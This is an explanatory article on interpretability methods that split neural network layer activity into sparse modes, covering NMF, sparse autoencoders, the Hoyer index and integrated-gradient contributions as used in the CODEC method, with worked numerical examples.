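# Sparse modes in neural network activations, and what sparsity measures such as the Hoyer index say about them

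## What does it mean to split a layer's activity into sparse modes?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those in the layer before. In an image classifier, the input numbers are pixel colours and the output numbers are scores for each class, but the numbers in the hidden layers between them are unlabelled and harder to interpret. One way to describe a hidden layer is to find patterns of activity that recur across many inputs, called modes, and write the activity on each input as a weighted sum of a few of them.

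### From a layer to a matrix

A layer's output is divided into channels. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a channel is a feature map, the result of running one detector at every position in the image. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, a channel is one hidden dimension. A hidden unit's activation is its value on a given input. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah et al., 2018) describes a convolutional layer's activations on one image as a cube, with two axes for position and a third for the channel. Deep layers often have 256 or 512 channels, according to *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018).

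Methods that search for modes use a data matrix X with one row per channel and one column per input, but they differ in how they handle positions within an image. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, introduce CODEC, which sums each channel's values over all positions. They run it on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so each layer yields a matrix with 50,000 columns. Collins and colleagues treat every position of every image as a separate input. (They also transpose the matrix, so channels are columns.) Summing discards the location of a pattern, whereas keeping positions separate makes it possible to draw each mode as a heat map over the image. For language models, the natural input is a token (a word or piece of a word), and Shafran, Geiger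 and Geva (2025) use one column per token in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*.

### Modes, loadings and reconstruction error

A mode is a list of weights, one for each channel. A loading is the weight with which a mode enters the reconstruction of one input. The modes form the columns of a matrix D, the dictionary, and the loadings fill a matrix Z with one row per mode and one column per input. The decomposition is then

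X ≈ DZ.

Suppose a layer has four channels and two modes. The mode (2, 1, 0, 0) appears when a photograph contains a dog, and the mode (0, 0, 1, 3) when it contains a car. Image 1 shows a dog and has loadings (1, 0). Image 2 shows a dog close up, with loadings (2, 0). Image 3 shows a car, with loadings (0, 1), and image 4 shows a dog beside a car, with loadings (1, 1). The activity on image 4 is therefore 1 × (2, 1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1, 3) = (2, 1, 1, 3). The same sum for the other images gives the full matrix X:

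| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Channel 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Channel 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Channel 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In practice a researcher has only this matrix and must infer the modes from it. Channel 1 is always twice channel 2, and channel 4 is always three times channel 3, so the four channels vary in two pairs. Column 2 is twice column 1, and column 4 is the sum of columns 1 and 3. Two modes are therefore enough, and columns 1 and 3 can be used as the modes because images 1 and 3 each happen to contain only one. Modes are rarely this easy to find in real layers.

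The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of X and those of DZ, which is zero here. Without the car mode, the decomposition would miss image 3 and half of image 4, and the error would be 20, compared with a sum of squares of 50 for the whole matrix. At this size, the decomposition is no smaller than the matrix, since it replaces 16 entries with eight weights and eight loadings. With 1,000 images, the matrix would have 4,000 entries and the decomposition would have 2,008.

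The scale of a mode is arbitrary, since doubling the dog mode to (4, 2, 0, 0) and halving its loadings leaves DZ unchanged. Hoyer pointed out in *Non-negative Sparse Coding* (2002) that if a method penalises large loadings, scaling the modes up and the loadings down can shrink the penalty towards zero. The usual remedy is to fix the length of each mode.

Writing image 4 as a sum also assumes that a layer's response to two things together is close to the sum of its responses to each. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested this on a vision transformer in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They added the network's representations of an elephant and a pink ball, then compared the sum with its representation of a picture containing both. The sum was closer to that representation than a baseline taken from the separate pictures was (p < 0.00001), whereas adding the raw pixels gave no such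 match (p ≈ 0.88). The test used about ten examples, so additivity looks like a reasonable approximation for that network and remains an assumption elsewhere.

### Three places where sparsity can sit

A list of numbers is sparse if most of its entries are zero or close to zero. In X ≈ DZ, "sparse" can describe the raw activity (a column of X), a mode (a column of D) or the loadings (a column of Z). In the example, each mode has two non-zero channels out of four. The raw activity on image 1 is just as sparse, but on image 4 all four channels are active, even though the modes that produce it are the same.

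Making the loadings sparser can make the modes less sparse. Suppose we add a third mode, (2, 1, 1, 3), for a dog beside a car. Image 4 then has one non-zero loading instead of two, and the total in Z falls from five to four. However, the new mode involves every channel, and the dictionary is longer. The reconstruction is exact with or without the third mode.

Hoyer ran into the same issue with images of 3 × 3 pixels, which he built from ten features: six single bars and four double bars. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates X by the product of two matrices without negative entries, rebuilt the images perfectly from the six single bars, but it didn't find all ten features at any dictionary size. When he added a penalty on the loadings, the method recovered all ten. The double bars are useful modes only if short descriptions are valuable in themselves, which can't be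 concluded from reconstruction error alone.

To interpret a sparsity score, we therefore need to know whether it describes the raw values, the modes or the loadings. Melander and colleagues compute the Hoyer index, which is 0 when all entries are equal and 1 when only one is non-zero, on the raw values across channels before they fit any modes. Shafran and colleagues impose sparsity on the modes, keeping only a small share of the channels in each. Most sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild their input from a few active loadings, impose it on the loadings. High sparsity in one of the three does not determine how sparse the other two are.

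### Why single channels are a poor unit

A channel often takes part in several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret channels one by one, even though that would be simpler than using modes. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and one in a vision model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such units are called polysemantic. In the four-image example, channel 1 would be polysemantic if the car mode were (1, 0, 1, 3). A value of 2 in that channel could then come from a dog with loading 1 or a car with loading 2, and we would need the other channels to tell which.

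The leading explanation for why channels are polysemantic is superposition. A layer with d channels has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than d features there must let some of them overlap. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explains that overlapping features interfere with one another, so superposition is useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Superposition is a hypothesis, and it does not imply that all channels are polysemantic. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview, notes that a network may have dedicated neurons for its most important or frequent features.

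The converse problem is that one concept can involve many channels. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, has several detectors for floppy ears, which differ slightly in the ear's droop, length and surroundings. In language models, Shafran and colleagues found that the days of the week share a core set of neurons, with other neurons exclusive to particular days. Anyone who examined those neurons one at a time would miss the group. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) starts from the assumption that concepts are spread across channels when it searches for them in convolutional networks.

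### Why principal components are hard to read

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard tool for finding patterns across many variables. It subtracts the mean of each channel and then finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. These directions give the smallest possible squared error on the centred data for a given number of components. On the four images, two components and the channel means rebuild the matrix exactly, so PCA fits as well as the original modes do.

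The first PCA component is roughly (0.63, 0.32, −0.22, −0.67) and accounts for about 85% of the variance. The second is (0.63, 0.32, 0.22, 0.67). Each involves all four channels, and the first amounts to "more dog and less car". Neither corresponds to anything in image 1, which contains a dog and no car. The channel means, (2, 1, 0.5, 1.5), correspond to one dog and half a car, so PCA has to remove the half car. It does this by adding 1.12 times the first component and subtracting 1.12 times the second. In channel 1, these contributions are +0.71 and −0.71, which cancel.

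Collins and colleagues say this cancellation is why individual principal components are hard to interpret. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, cites a comparison of k-means clustering, PCA and NMF on image networks in which NMF produced the most interpretable concepts. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* makes a similar judgement from experience, but notes that groups without negative entries represent the activations less efficiently. A more readable set of modes is therefore either less accurate or larger.

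### Where the method came from

Sparse modes were fitted to images before they were used on artificial networks. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) wanted to account for the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. They fitted 192 modes to 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings, minimising the reconstruction error plus a penalty for spreading activity over many loadings. Most of the resulting modes were small oriented patterns, each confined to one part of the patch, and they resembled the receptive fields of simple cells. Principal components of natural image patches did not have this local form.

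Lee and Seung (1999), in *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*, replaced the sparseness penalty with a requirement that no number be negative. From 2,429 images of faces, they obtained 49 modes that looked like noses, mouths and other facial parts. Because each mode can only add to the image, many weights and loadings end up at zero without an explicit penalty. Lee and Seung did not expect the method to work on every collection of images, and thought it would likely fail on objects seen from very different viewpoints.

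In 2018 researchers applied non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to the activations of trained image networks. NMF requires non-negative values, which many of these networks produce because their rectified linear function (ReLU) sets negative values to zero. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* finds separate groups for each image, so they do not carry over to the next. Collins and colleagues factorised whole sets of images together, so the same mode could recur across them. How finely a layer divides depends on how many modes the researcher requests. On photographs of a gymnast, a single mode covered most of her body. Two modes separated her midsection from her limbs, three also distinguished her arms from her legs, and adding a fourth picked out the beam.

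Work on language followed a partly separate path. Klindt and colleagues list sparse decompositions of word vectors from 2012 onwards and of BERT, an early transformer, in 2021. Sparse autoencoders on language models became prominent in 2023 with work by Cunningham and colleagues and with *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic. The dictionaries also grew, from four modes for a layer with hundreds of channels in Collins's gymnast example to more than 4,000 for a layer of 512 neurons in *Towards Monosemanticity*. This literature usually calls modes features. With that many modes, a good fit means little by itself, because one mode per channel is already enough to rebuild any non-negative activity perfectly. Any useful structure in the modes therefore has to come from the limit on the loadings.

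### The two choices every method makes

Every method has to settle what to decompose and which constraints to impose. The main examples so far differ on both:

| Work | What it decomposes | Modes | Loadings | Sparsity imposed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olshausen and Field | image patches | either sign | either sign | loadings |
| Lee and Seung | face images, word counts | non-negative | non-negative | nothing directly |
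| Collins and colleagues | activations | non-negative | non-negative | nothing directly |
| Cunningham and colleagues | activations | either sign | non-negative | loadings |
| Shafran and colleagues | activations | either sign | non-negative | modes |
| Melander and colleagues | contributions, with activations for comparison | non-negative | non-negative | loadings and modes |

Many descriptions can fit the same data equally well, and a method's constraints decide which one it returns. In the dog and car example, the two modes, the three modes and the principal components were all equally accurate. Decomposing contributions instead of activations changes the question. A contribution estimates how much a hidden unit raises or lowers a chosen output on a given input. On image 4 the car channels are active at 1 and 3, which shows that the car is present, but their contributions to the score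 for "dog" may be zero or negative. Melander and colleagues reconstructed both kinds of matrix about equally well, with an average R² (the share of variance accounted for) of 0.85 for contributions and 0.84 for activations, so the quality of the fit gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

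## How much does a hidden unit contribute to the output?

An activation measures how strongly an input drives a hidden unit, but not how that unit affects the output. Suppose a network computes y = 3a − 2b from two hidden units, and an image gives them the activations a = 1 and b = 4. Unit a raises the output by 3 and unit b lowers it by 8, so the output is −5. Ranking the units by activation would put b first, which is wrong if we want to find the unit that supports a high output.

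Neuroscientists call what drives a unit, such as an edge or a patch of fur, its receptive field. They call what the unit drives its projective field, which in this example comes down to the weights 3 and −2. Melander and colleagues define a unit's contribution as the combination of the two. Activations reflect only the receptive field. They are never negative after a ReLU, so their sign doesn't show whether a unit raises or lowers the output.

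If y = 3a − 2b, we can find the contributions of a and b by multiplying each activation by its weight. In a deep network, no single weight connects a hidden unit to the output, because the unit's effect passes through later layers and depends on the other units' activations. We therefore replace the weight with the gradient of the output with respect to the unit's activation.

### Activation times gradient

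The gradient ∂y/∂hⱼ is the rate at which the output y changes when hidden unit j changes slightly and the rest of its layer stays fixed. The simplest estimate of a contribution is

hⱼ × ∂y/∂hⱼ.

This takes little compute, because one forward pass gives the activations and one backward pass gives all the gradients. A more general version replaces hⱼ with hⱼ − h′ⱼ, where h′ⱼ is the unit's activation on a baseline input that represents the absence of content, such as a black image. Melander and colleagues usually set h′ⱼ to zero for image classifiers.

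In the example, the gradients are 3 and −2, so the contributions are 3 and −8 as before. But in a nonlinear network, the gradient only describes the slope near the current activations, and multiplying it by the whole activation assumes that this slope holds down to the baseline. The function y = min(h, 1), for instance, rises with h until it reaches 1 and then stays flat, which is called saturation. At h = 3 the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so activation times gradient is 0, even though the output would drop to 0 without the unit.

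The estimate can also be too large. If y = max(h − 1, 0) and h = 1.1, the output is 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so the estimate, h times the gradient, is 1.1. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) describes this overshoot, but its example places the input just below the threshold, where the gradient is in fact zero.

### Integrated gradients for hidden units

Both errors come from using the slope at a single point. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed adding up the slopes along the path x′ + α(x − x′), where x′ is a baseline input, x is the actual input, and α runs from 0 to 1. They used this method, called integrated gradients, to divide the output among input features such as pixels. If x is a photograph and x′ is a black image, the photograph fades in from black along the path.

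The same idea works for hidden units. As the photograph fades in, each unit's activation moves. At every small step we multiply the unit's movement by the gradient at that point, then add up the products:

Cⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂hⱼ)(dhⱼ/dα) dα.

Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced this quantity as "conductance". They calculated it from how much of each pixel's attribution flows through a unit. Their implementation was slow, and they limited one of their main tests to 100 images. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) then showed that the sum over pixels can be eliminated, which gives the shorter formula above. *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to the first hidden layer of a model of the retina. Melander and colleagues, who credit Tanaka's group with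 this version, use it at any layer.

The main attraction of integrated gradients is completeness, meaning that the contributions in a layer add up to the change in the output. By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at the rate

dy/dα = Σⱼ (∂y/∂hⱼ)(dhⱼ/dα).

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

y(x) − y(x′) = Σⱼ Cⱼ.

The contributions of the hidden units sum to the output target minus its value on the baseline. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that this property lets us interpret each attribution as a portion of the change. Melander and colleagues give the full statement in their supplement, but their main text leaves out the baseline term and says that contributions sum to the output target. That holds only when the target is zero on the baseline, and the raw score for a class may well not be zero on a black image.

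Completeness also requires that the input affect the output only through the chosen layer. In a transformer, a running sum called the residual stream carries information past the attention layers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) inside each block, so the contributions in those layers are incomplete. Melander and colleagues found that removing an attention layer or an MLP from one block of a vision transformer lowered performance by only about 10%.

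Integrated gradients and activation times gradient agree if the network is linear after the chosen layer, even if earlier layers are nonlinear. If y = Σⱼ wⱼhⱼ + c, the gradient for unit j is wⱼ at every point on the path, so the integral is wⱼ(hⱼ − h′ⱼ), which is activation times gradient with the activation measured relative to the baseline h′ⱼ.

They differ for the saturated unit. As h rises from 0 to 3, the gradient of min(h, 1) is 1 until h reaches 1 and 0 after that. The integral is therefore 1, which matches the change in the output. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a limited number of steps, and CODEC takes the gradient at the end of each step. With ten steps, h takes the values 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and so on up to 3. Only the first three are below 1, and each adds 0.3, so the estimate is 0.9. A hundred steps would give 0.99.

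Sundararajan and colleagues suggest using between 20 and 300 steps, but CODEC uses ten by default. Shrikumar and colleagues found that going from 10 to 100 steps barely changed how well contributions predicted the effect of removing neurons from a digit classifier. This suggests that ten may be enough, although the digit classifier is much simpler than the networks CODEC analyses.

### The path is a choice

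A hidden unit's contribution depends on the path from the baseline to the input, even when the integrals are exact. Let y = min(h₁, h₂), where h₁ = x and h₂ = max(0, 4x − 1), and let x rise from 0 to 1. Both units start at 0, and they finish at 1 and 3. Along the straight line between these end points in activation space, h₁ is always the smaller unit, so it receives the entire change of 1 in y. If we instead follow the activations that the input produces as x rises, h₂ stays at 0 until x = 1/4 and remains the smaller unit until x = 1/3, so it receives 1/3 and h₁ receives 2/3. On both paths, the contributions add up to the full change in y. CODEC follows the activations that the input produces, partly because this makes it possible to trace each contribution back to the pixels.

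Sundararajan and colleagues used the function min(x₁, x₂) to compare integrated gradients with a method from economics that averages over many paths. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, integrated gradients gave all the credit to x₁, while the other method split it equally. They thought it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other", but they proved that the straight path is the only single path that always gives equal credit to variables with identical roles and values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts that such proofs strengthen the case for integrated gradients, but points out that the proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

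Agreement between attribution methods doesn't establish how much a hidden unit contributes either. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that the usual axioms, including completeness, tend to produce similar attributions, so two methods may agree only because they share those axioms.

### How CODEC computes contributions

Melander and colleagues apply the method mainly to ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier. For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they take the network's largest logit (the raw score for a class, before conversion to a probability). They then use integrated gradients with ten steps to compute how much every hidden unit contributes to that logit. They use only one logit per image because computing contributions to all 1,000 would produce a three-dimensional array (inputs by neurons by logits) for every layer.

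The next step is to sum each channel's attributions over image positions. Completeness makes this total the channel's share of the change in the logit. Activations have no equivalent property, so their sum over positions measures only the channel's total activity.

Finally, they separate positive from negative contributions and use only the positive ones to find modes. The resulting matrix depends on whether they split the contributions before or after summing over positions. Suppose a channel contributes +5 at one position, −4 at another and nothing elsewhere. Splitting first gives a positive part of 5 and a negative part of −4, while summing first gives a positive part of 1 and no negative part. The main text describes splitting first, but an equation in the supplement sums first. In either case, the values used in the decomposition no longer add up to the change in the logit, because the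 negative part is missing.

Contributions take a modest amount of time to compute for a network of this size. On one graphics card, integrated gradients took about 293 milliseconds per image across all 16 measured layers, or 4.1 hours for the full set. A version of activation times gradient with normalised gradients took 93 milliseconds per image, or 1.3 hours. The gap was wider on Gemma-3n, a language model with 5.44 billion parameters, where integrated gradients took roughly 8 seconds for a passage of 128 tokens and the faster method took 0.72 seconds. Melander and colleagues only timed the contributions on Gemma-3n and did not fit any modes there.

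### Which output should the contributions explain?

A unit's contribution is defined only with respect to a particular number, such as the largest logit. CODEC was also tested with the sum of the top few logits, the entropy of the output (a measure of how uncertain the network is) and the difference between the top two logits.

Suppose a network has only two classes, "dog" and "wolf", and both logits are 0 on the baseline. Unit P responds to fur and adds 4 to both logits. Unit Q responds to a collar, adding 2 to "dog" and subtracting 1 from "wolf". The final logits are 6 and 3, and the contributions are as follows:

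| Target | Unit P | Unit Q | What it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 4 | 2 | What supports the network's answer? |
| Sum of the top two logits | 8 | 1 | What raises the leading candidates together? |
| Entropy, in bits | 0 | −0.72 | What makes the network less certain? |
| Top logit minus second | 0 | 3 | Why this answer and not the runner-up? |

P is the more important unit for the largest logit, but it doesn't help distinguish a dog from a wolf. Shrikumar and colleagues subtracted a neuron's average contribution across all classes, because a neuron that raises every logit equally has no effect on the final probabilities. Taking the difference between the top two logits similarly cancels whatever a neuron adds equally to both. Melander and colleagues could decompose contributions to this difference about as accurately as contributions to the largest logit, with an R² above 0.85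 in the four layers they analysed.

The largest logit belongs to whichever class the network predicts, so a photograph of a dog contributes a column about the "dog" score if the network classifies it correctly, and a column about the "wolf" score if the network predicts "wolf". The matrix therefore depends on the network's predictions even before we fit any modes, which matters when we later compare modes with classes.

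For the vision transformer, Melander and colleagues used the probability of the predicted class instead of its logit. A probability takes the competing classes into account, but it flattens near 1 when the network is confident. Shrikumar and colleagues chose logits to avoid this kind of saturation.

### Are contributions causal?

Melander and colleagues call a contribution "a direct causal measure", which is partly right. A contribution is computed from the network's own gradients, so it reflects how the output depends on a unit, whereas a correlation between activations and classes does not. But the usual test of a causal claim is an intervention, which here means setting the unit to another value and running the network again to see how the output changes. Integrated gradients never changes a unit on its own. It estimates the unit's share of the change in output when the whole layer changes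 together. The supplement to the CODEC paper describes a positive contribution more carefully, as one that "predicts a decrease" in the target if we remove the unit.

That prediction can fail when units interact. If y = min(h₁ + h₂, 1), with both units at 1 and a baseline of 0, each unit contributes 1/2, yet removing either one changes nothing because the other keeps the output at 1. If y = h₁ × h₂ instead, each unit again contributes 1/2, but removing either one reduces the output to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues note that contributions match the effect of resetting all the neurons in a layer to their baseline values, but not necessarily the effect of resetting only some.

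These errors can be large in real networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed channels one at a time from an ImageNet classifier and measured the drop in the top class's score. Over 100 images, the drop had a correlation of 0.79 with integrated gradients and only 0.07 with activation. This is good evidence that a channel's contribution is a better guide than its activation to what the channel does. Activation times gradient did even better, at 0.92, but they warn that removing single channels favours it artificially, because the test resembles a gradient calculation. When they instead used each measure to choose five channels for telling classes apart, integrated gradients led by 69% to 57%.

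When Shrikumar and colleagues removed a tenth of a layer's neurons at once, integrated gradients and the gradient times the difference from baseline had almost the same prediction error. In the first convolutional layer of their digit classifier, the average errors were 457.9 and 457.3, respectively, so the completeness of integrated gradients did not improve its predictions there.

A hidden unit's contribution also depends on the baseline activation we compare it with. For y = min(h, 1) at h = 3, the contribution is 1 if the baseline activation is 0, but 0 if it is 2. Both answers are correct, so a contribution is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

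Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues make the most general objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024). They ask whether we can use an attribution to predict how the output would respond to a small change in a feature from its current value. They consider methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. A method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

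A hidden unit's contribution to the output doesn't show how the output would change if the unit's activation h changed slightly. For example, the functions min(h, 1), max(h − 2, 0) and min(h, 4 − h) all equal 0 at h = 0 and 1 at h = 3. With a baseline of 0, any complete method must therefore give h a contribution of 1 at h = 3 in all three cases. But increasing h slightly from 3 leaves the first output unchanged, raises the second and lowers the third.

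Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this. Any test that relies only on a complete and linear attribution does no better in the worst case than random guessing, provided that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest and the possible models include enough piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks typically do. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well attribution methods could identify whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients was close to guessing in nearly every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

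The theorem is about input features, but it also applies to hidden units, because we can treat a hidden layer as the input and the rest of the network as the model. It is only a limited objection to CODEC, because it concerns small changes around a unit's current value, while removing a unit moves it all the way to a baseline. The theorem also doesn't apply to linear models. In ResNet-50, only an averaging step and one linear layer follow the last block, so setting a channel there to its baseline values changes the logit by exactly the channel's contribution. This isn't guaranteed for earlier blocks, because many nonlinear layers follow them.

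*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) raises a separate problem by proving that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on different models performing equally well, so it is mainly a reason for caution about generalising a ranking from one trained network to another, and less an objection to measuring contributions within one network.

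No one seems to have published a direct rebuttal of Bilodeau's theorem. As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly with altered inputs, which for a hidden layer means altering its channels. Doing this for every channel would take a lot of computation, because the last block of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, and removing them one at a time on 50,000 images would take more than 100 million runs. Gradient estimates are a practical way to decide which channels are worth testing, and Melander and colleagues do then remove the channels they identify from their modes.

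## How are the modes and their loadings found?

Once we have an activation or a contribution for every channel on every input, we look for a dictionary of modes, D, and a matrix of loadings, Z, whose product is close to the data matrix X. If we knew either the modes or the loadings, finding the other would be a routine least-squares problem. We know neither at the start, so matrix factorisation improves D and Z in turn. A sparse autoencoder instead trains a small network, the encoder, to compute the loadings from the input, and learns the modes at the same time.

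### Non-negative matrix factorisation

NMF allows only zero or positive entries in X, D and Z, and minimises the squared reconstruction error ‖X − DZ‖². The standard algorithm, which Lee and Seung published in 2001, fills D and Z with random positive numbers and then alternates between two updates:

Z ← Z ⊗ (DᵀX) ⊘ (DᵀDZ)

D ← D ⊗ (XZᵀ) ⊘ (DZZᵀ)

Here ⊗ and ⊘ multiply and divide entry by entry, and Dᵀ is D with its rows and columns swapped. In the update for Z, the numerator measures each mode's overlap with the data, and the denominator measures its overlap with the current reconstruction. If the reconstruction contains too little of a mode, the ratio is above 1 and the loading grows.

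Image 4 in the dog and car example has channel values (2, 1, 1, 3). Suppose the dog mode (2, 1, 0, 0) and the car mode (0, 0, 1, 3) are already known, and their loadings start at 0.5 and 2. The reconstruction is then (1, 0.5, 2, 6). The dog mode's overlap is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 with the data and 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 with the reconstruction, so its loading doubles to 1. The car mode's overlaps are 10 and 20, so its loading halves to 1. Both loadings are correct after one update because the modes share no channels. When modes do share channels, correcting one loading changes what the others should be, so the algorithm needs many rounds.

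These updates need no step size, and they can't produce negative numbers because they only multiply and divide non-negative ones. But they don't guarantee the best possible answer. Hoyer (2004) explains in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints* that the error is convex (it has a single valley) in D alone and in Z alone, but not in the two together. The algorithm can therefore settle on modes that no small change would improve, and another random start may lead to different modes.

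NMF also gives us no control over sparsity, since its zeros are only a side effect. Hoyer reproduced Lee and Seung's facial parts on their collection of faces, but when he used a second collection with less carefully aligned photographs, the modes covered the whole face. On patches of natural scenes, NMF found round blobs instead of oriented edges.

### Fixing the sparsity with a projection

Hoyer addressed this by letting the user choose a Hoyer index for the modes, the loadings or both, and minimising the same error under that constraint. After each small step that reduces the error, the algorithm projects every constrained vector, which means moving it to the nearest non-negative vector with the required index. The index depends on the ratio of the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) to the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), so the projection keeps a mode's L2 norm and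 changes its L1 norm.

For a mode with four channels, the index is simply 2 minus the ratio. The mode (4, 2, 2, 1) has an L1 norm of 9 and an L2 norm of 5, which gives an index of 0.2. To raise the index to 0.6, the projection has to bring the L1 norm down to 7:

1. Subtract 0.5 from every entry, giving (3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5). The sum is now 7, but the L2 norm has dropped to 4.12.
2. Stretch the entries away from their mean of 1.75 until the L2 norm is 5 again, giving (4.62, 1.34, 1.34, −0.30).
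3. Set the negative entry to zero and repeat the procedure on the other three, giving (4.74, 1.13, 1.13, 0).

The large entry has grown, the middle ones have shrunk and the smallest has become zero. In principle the projection could take as many rounds as the mode has channels, but in Hoyer's tests, with up to 10,000 dimensions, it typically took only a few.

Whether to constrain the modes or the loadings to be sparse depends on what we expect of the data. Hoyer gives the example of a doctor looking for diseases in a table of patients and symptoms. Most diseases are rare, but each may cause many symptoms, so the loadings should be sparse and the modes need not be. His constraint on the loadings applies to each row of Z, so each mode is active on few inputs, though every mode could still be active on a single input.

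The choice of what to constrain, and how strongly, can completely change the modes. With an index of 0.8 for the modes, Hoyer obtained local facial parts much like those of ordinary NMF. When he instead set the index of the loadings to 0.8 and left the modes unconstrained, each mode became a whole face, because a mode that appears in few images has to account for more of each one. On the poorly aligned faces, raising the index of the modes from 0.5 to 0.75 changed them from whole faces to parts. On natural scenes, an index of 0.85 for the loadings produced the oriented edges that plain NMF had missed. A sparsity constraint can therefore find structure that non-negativity alone misses, but the user's choice of constraint partly determines what kind of structure it finds.

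### Limiting the number of non-zero entries

An L0 constraint sets a maximum number of non-zero entries, which is easier to interpret than a target index. In *Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Using ℓ0-Constraints*, Peharz, Stark and Pernkopf built such a method from the multiplicative updates. These updates multiply each entry by a ratio, so an entry that is zero stays at zero. We can therefore set entries to zero and continue with ordinary NMF without losing the sparsity.

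To limit the number of channels in each mode, the algorithm first sets every entry of D to 1 and updates D for several rounds with the loadings fixed. It then keeps the L largest entries of each mode, sets the others to zero, and updates both D and the loadings. This cycle repeats, and because D is reset to 1 each time, deleted channels can return.

Limiting the number of modes per input is harder, because the algorithm must choose which modes to use, and no known method finds the best combination quickly in every case. Peharz and colleagues use a greedy search, which picks the mode that overlaps most with the input, fits its loading, subtracts the result from the input, and then looks for the mode that best matches what is left. On image 4, with both modes scaled to length 1, the search picks the car mode first because it has the larger overlap (3.16 against 2.24). Subtracting it leaves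 (2, 1, 0, 0), which the dog mode matches exactly. With a limit of one mode per input, the description of image 4 would leave out the dog.

On the poorly aligned faces, Peharz and colleagues fitted 25 modes under three different limits. They then ran Hoyer's method with the index set to the average that their own modes had reached:

| Average Hoyer index of the modes | Non-zero pixels, L0 limit | Non-zero pixels, Hoyer's method | Signal-to-error ratio, L0 limit | Signal-to-error ratio, Hoyer's method |
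|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 33% | 52% | 14.73 dB | 15.07 dB |
| 0.60 | 25% | 43% | 14.57 dB | 14.95 dB |
| 0.73 | 10% | 19% | 13.89 dB | 14.28 dB |

Hoyer's method reconstructed the faces slightly better but took about seven times as long. At the same average Hoyer index, its modes contained far more non-zero pixels, nearly twice as many in the sparsest case. A mode can have a high Hoyer index and still contain small values that an L0 limit would remove, so two dictionaries with the same index can differ considerably in how many channels we would have to inspect.

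### Semi-NMF for language models

NMF can't be applied directly to the MLP activations of most current language models, because these include negative values. Semi-NMF allows negative values in the modes but still requires the loadings to be non-negative. Shafran and colleagues write the decomposition as A ≈ ZY, where Z contains the modes and Y the loadings. In the notation used so far, this is X ≈ DZ, with the modes in D and the loadings in Z.

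Since the modes can have either sign, their update is an ordinary least-squares solution, which takes one step:

D ← XZᵀ(ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The small constant λ, multiplied by the identity matrix I, keeps the inverse well behaved when two modes have almost the same loadings. The loadings must stay non-negative, so they have a multiplicative update:

Z ← Z ⊗ √( ([DᵀX]₊ + [DᵀD]₋Z) ⊘ ([DᵀX]₋ + [DᵀD]₊Z) )

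The subscripts + and − denote the magnitudes of the positive and negative entries, with zeros elsewhere. The numerator contains the terms that increase a loading, and the denominator contains those that decrease it. If no entries are negative, the rule uses the square root of the NMF ratio, so it changes the loadings in the same direction but in smaller steps.

A non-negative loading can't reverse a mode's sign. If the mode is (1, −1) and the activity is (3, −3), the updates approach a loading of 3. If the activity is (−3, 3), the loading goes to 0, and the dictionary needs a second mode, (−1, 1), to describe it. Two opposite concepts therefore require two modes, even when the network represents them along one line.

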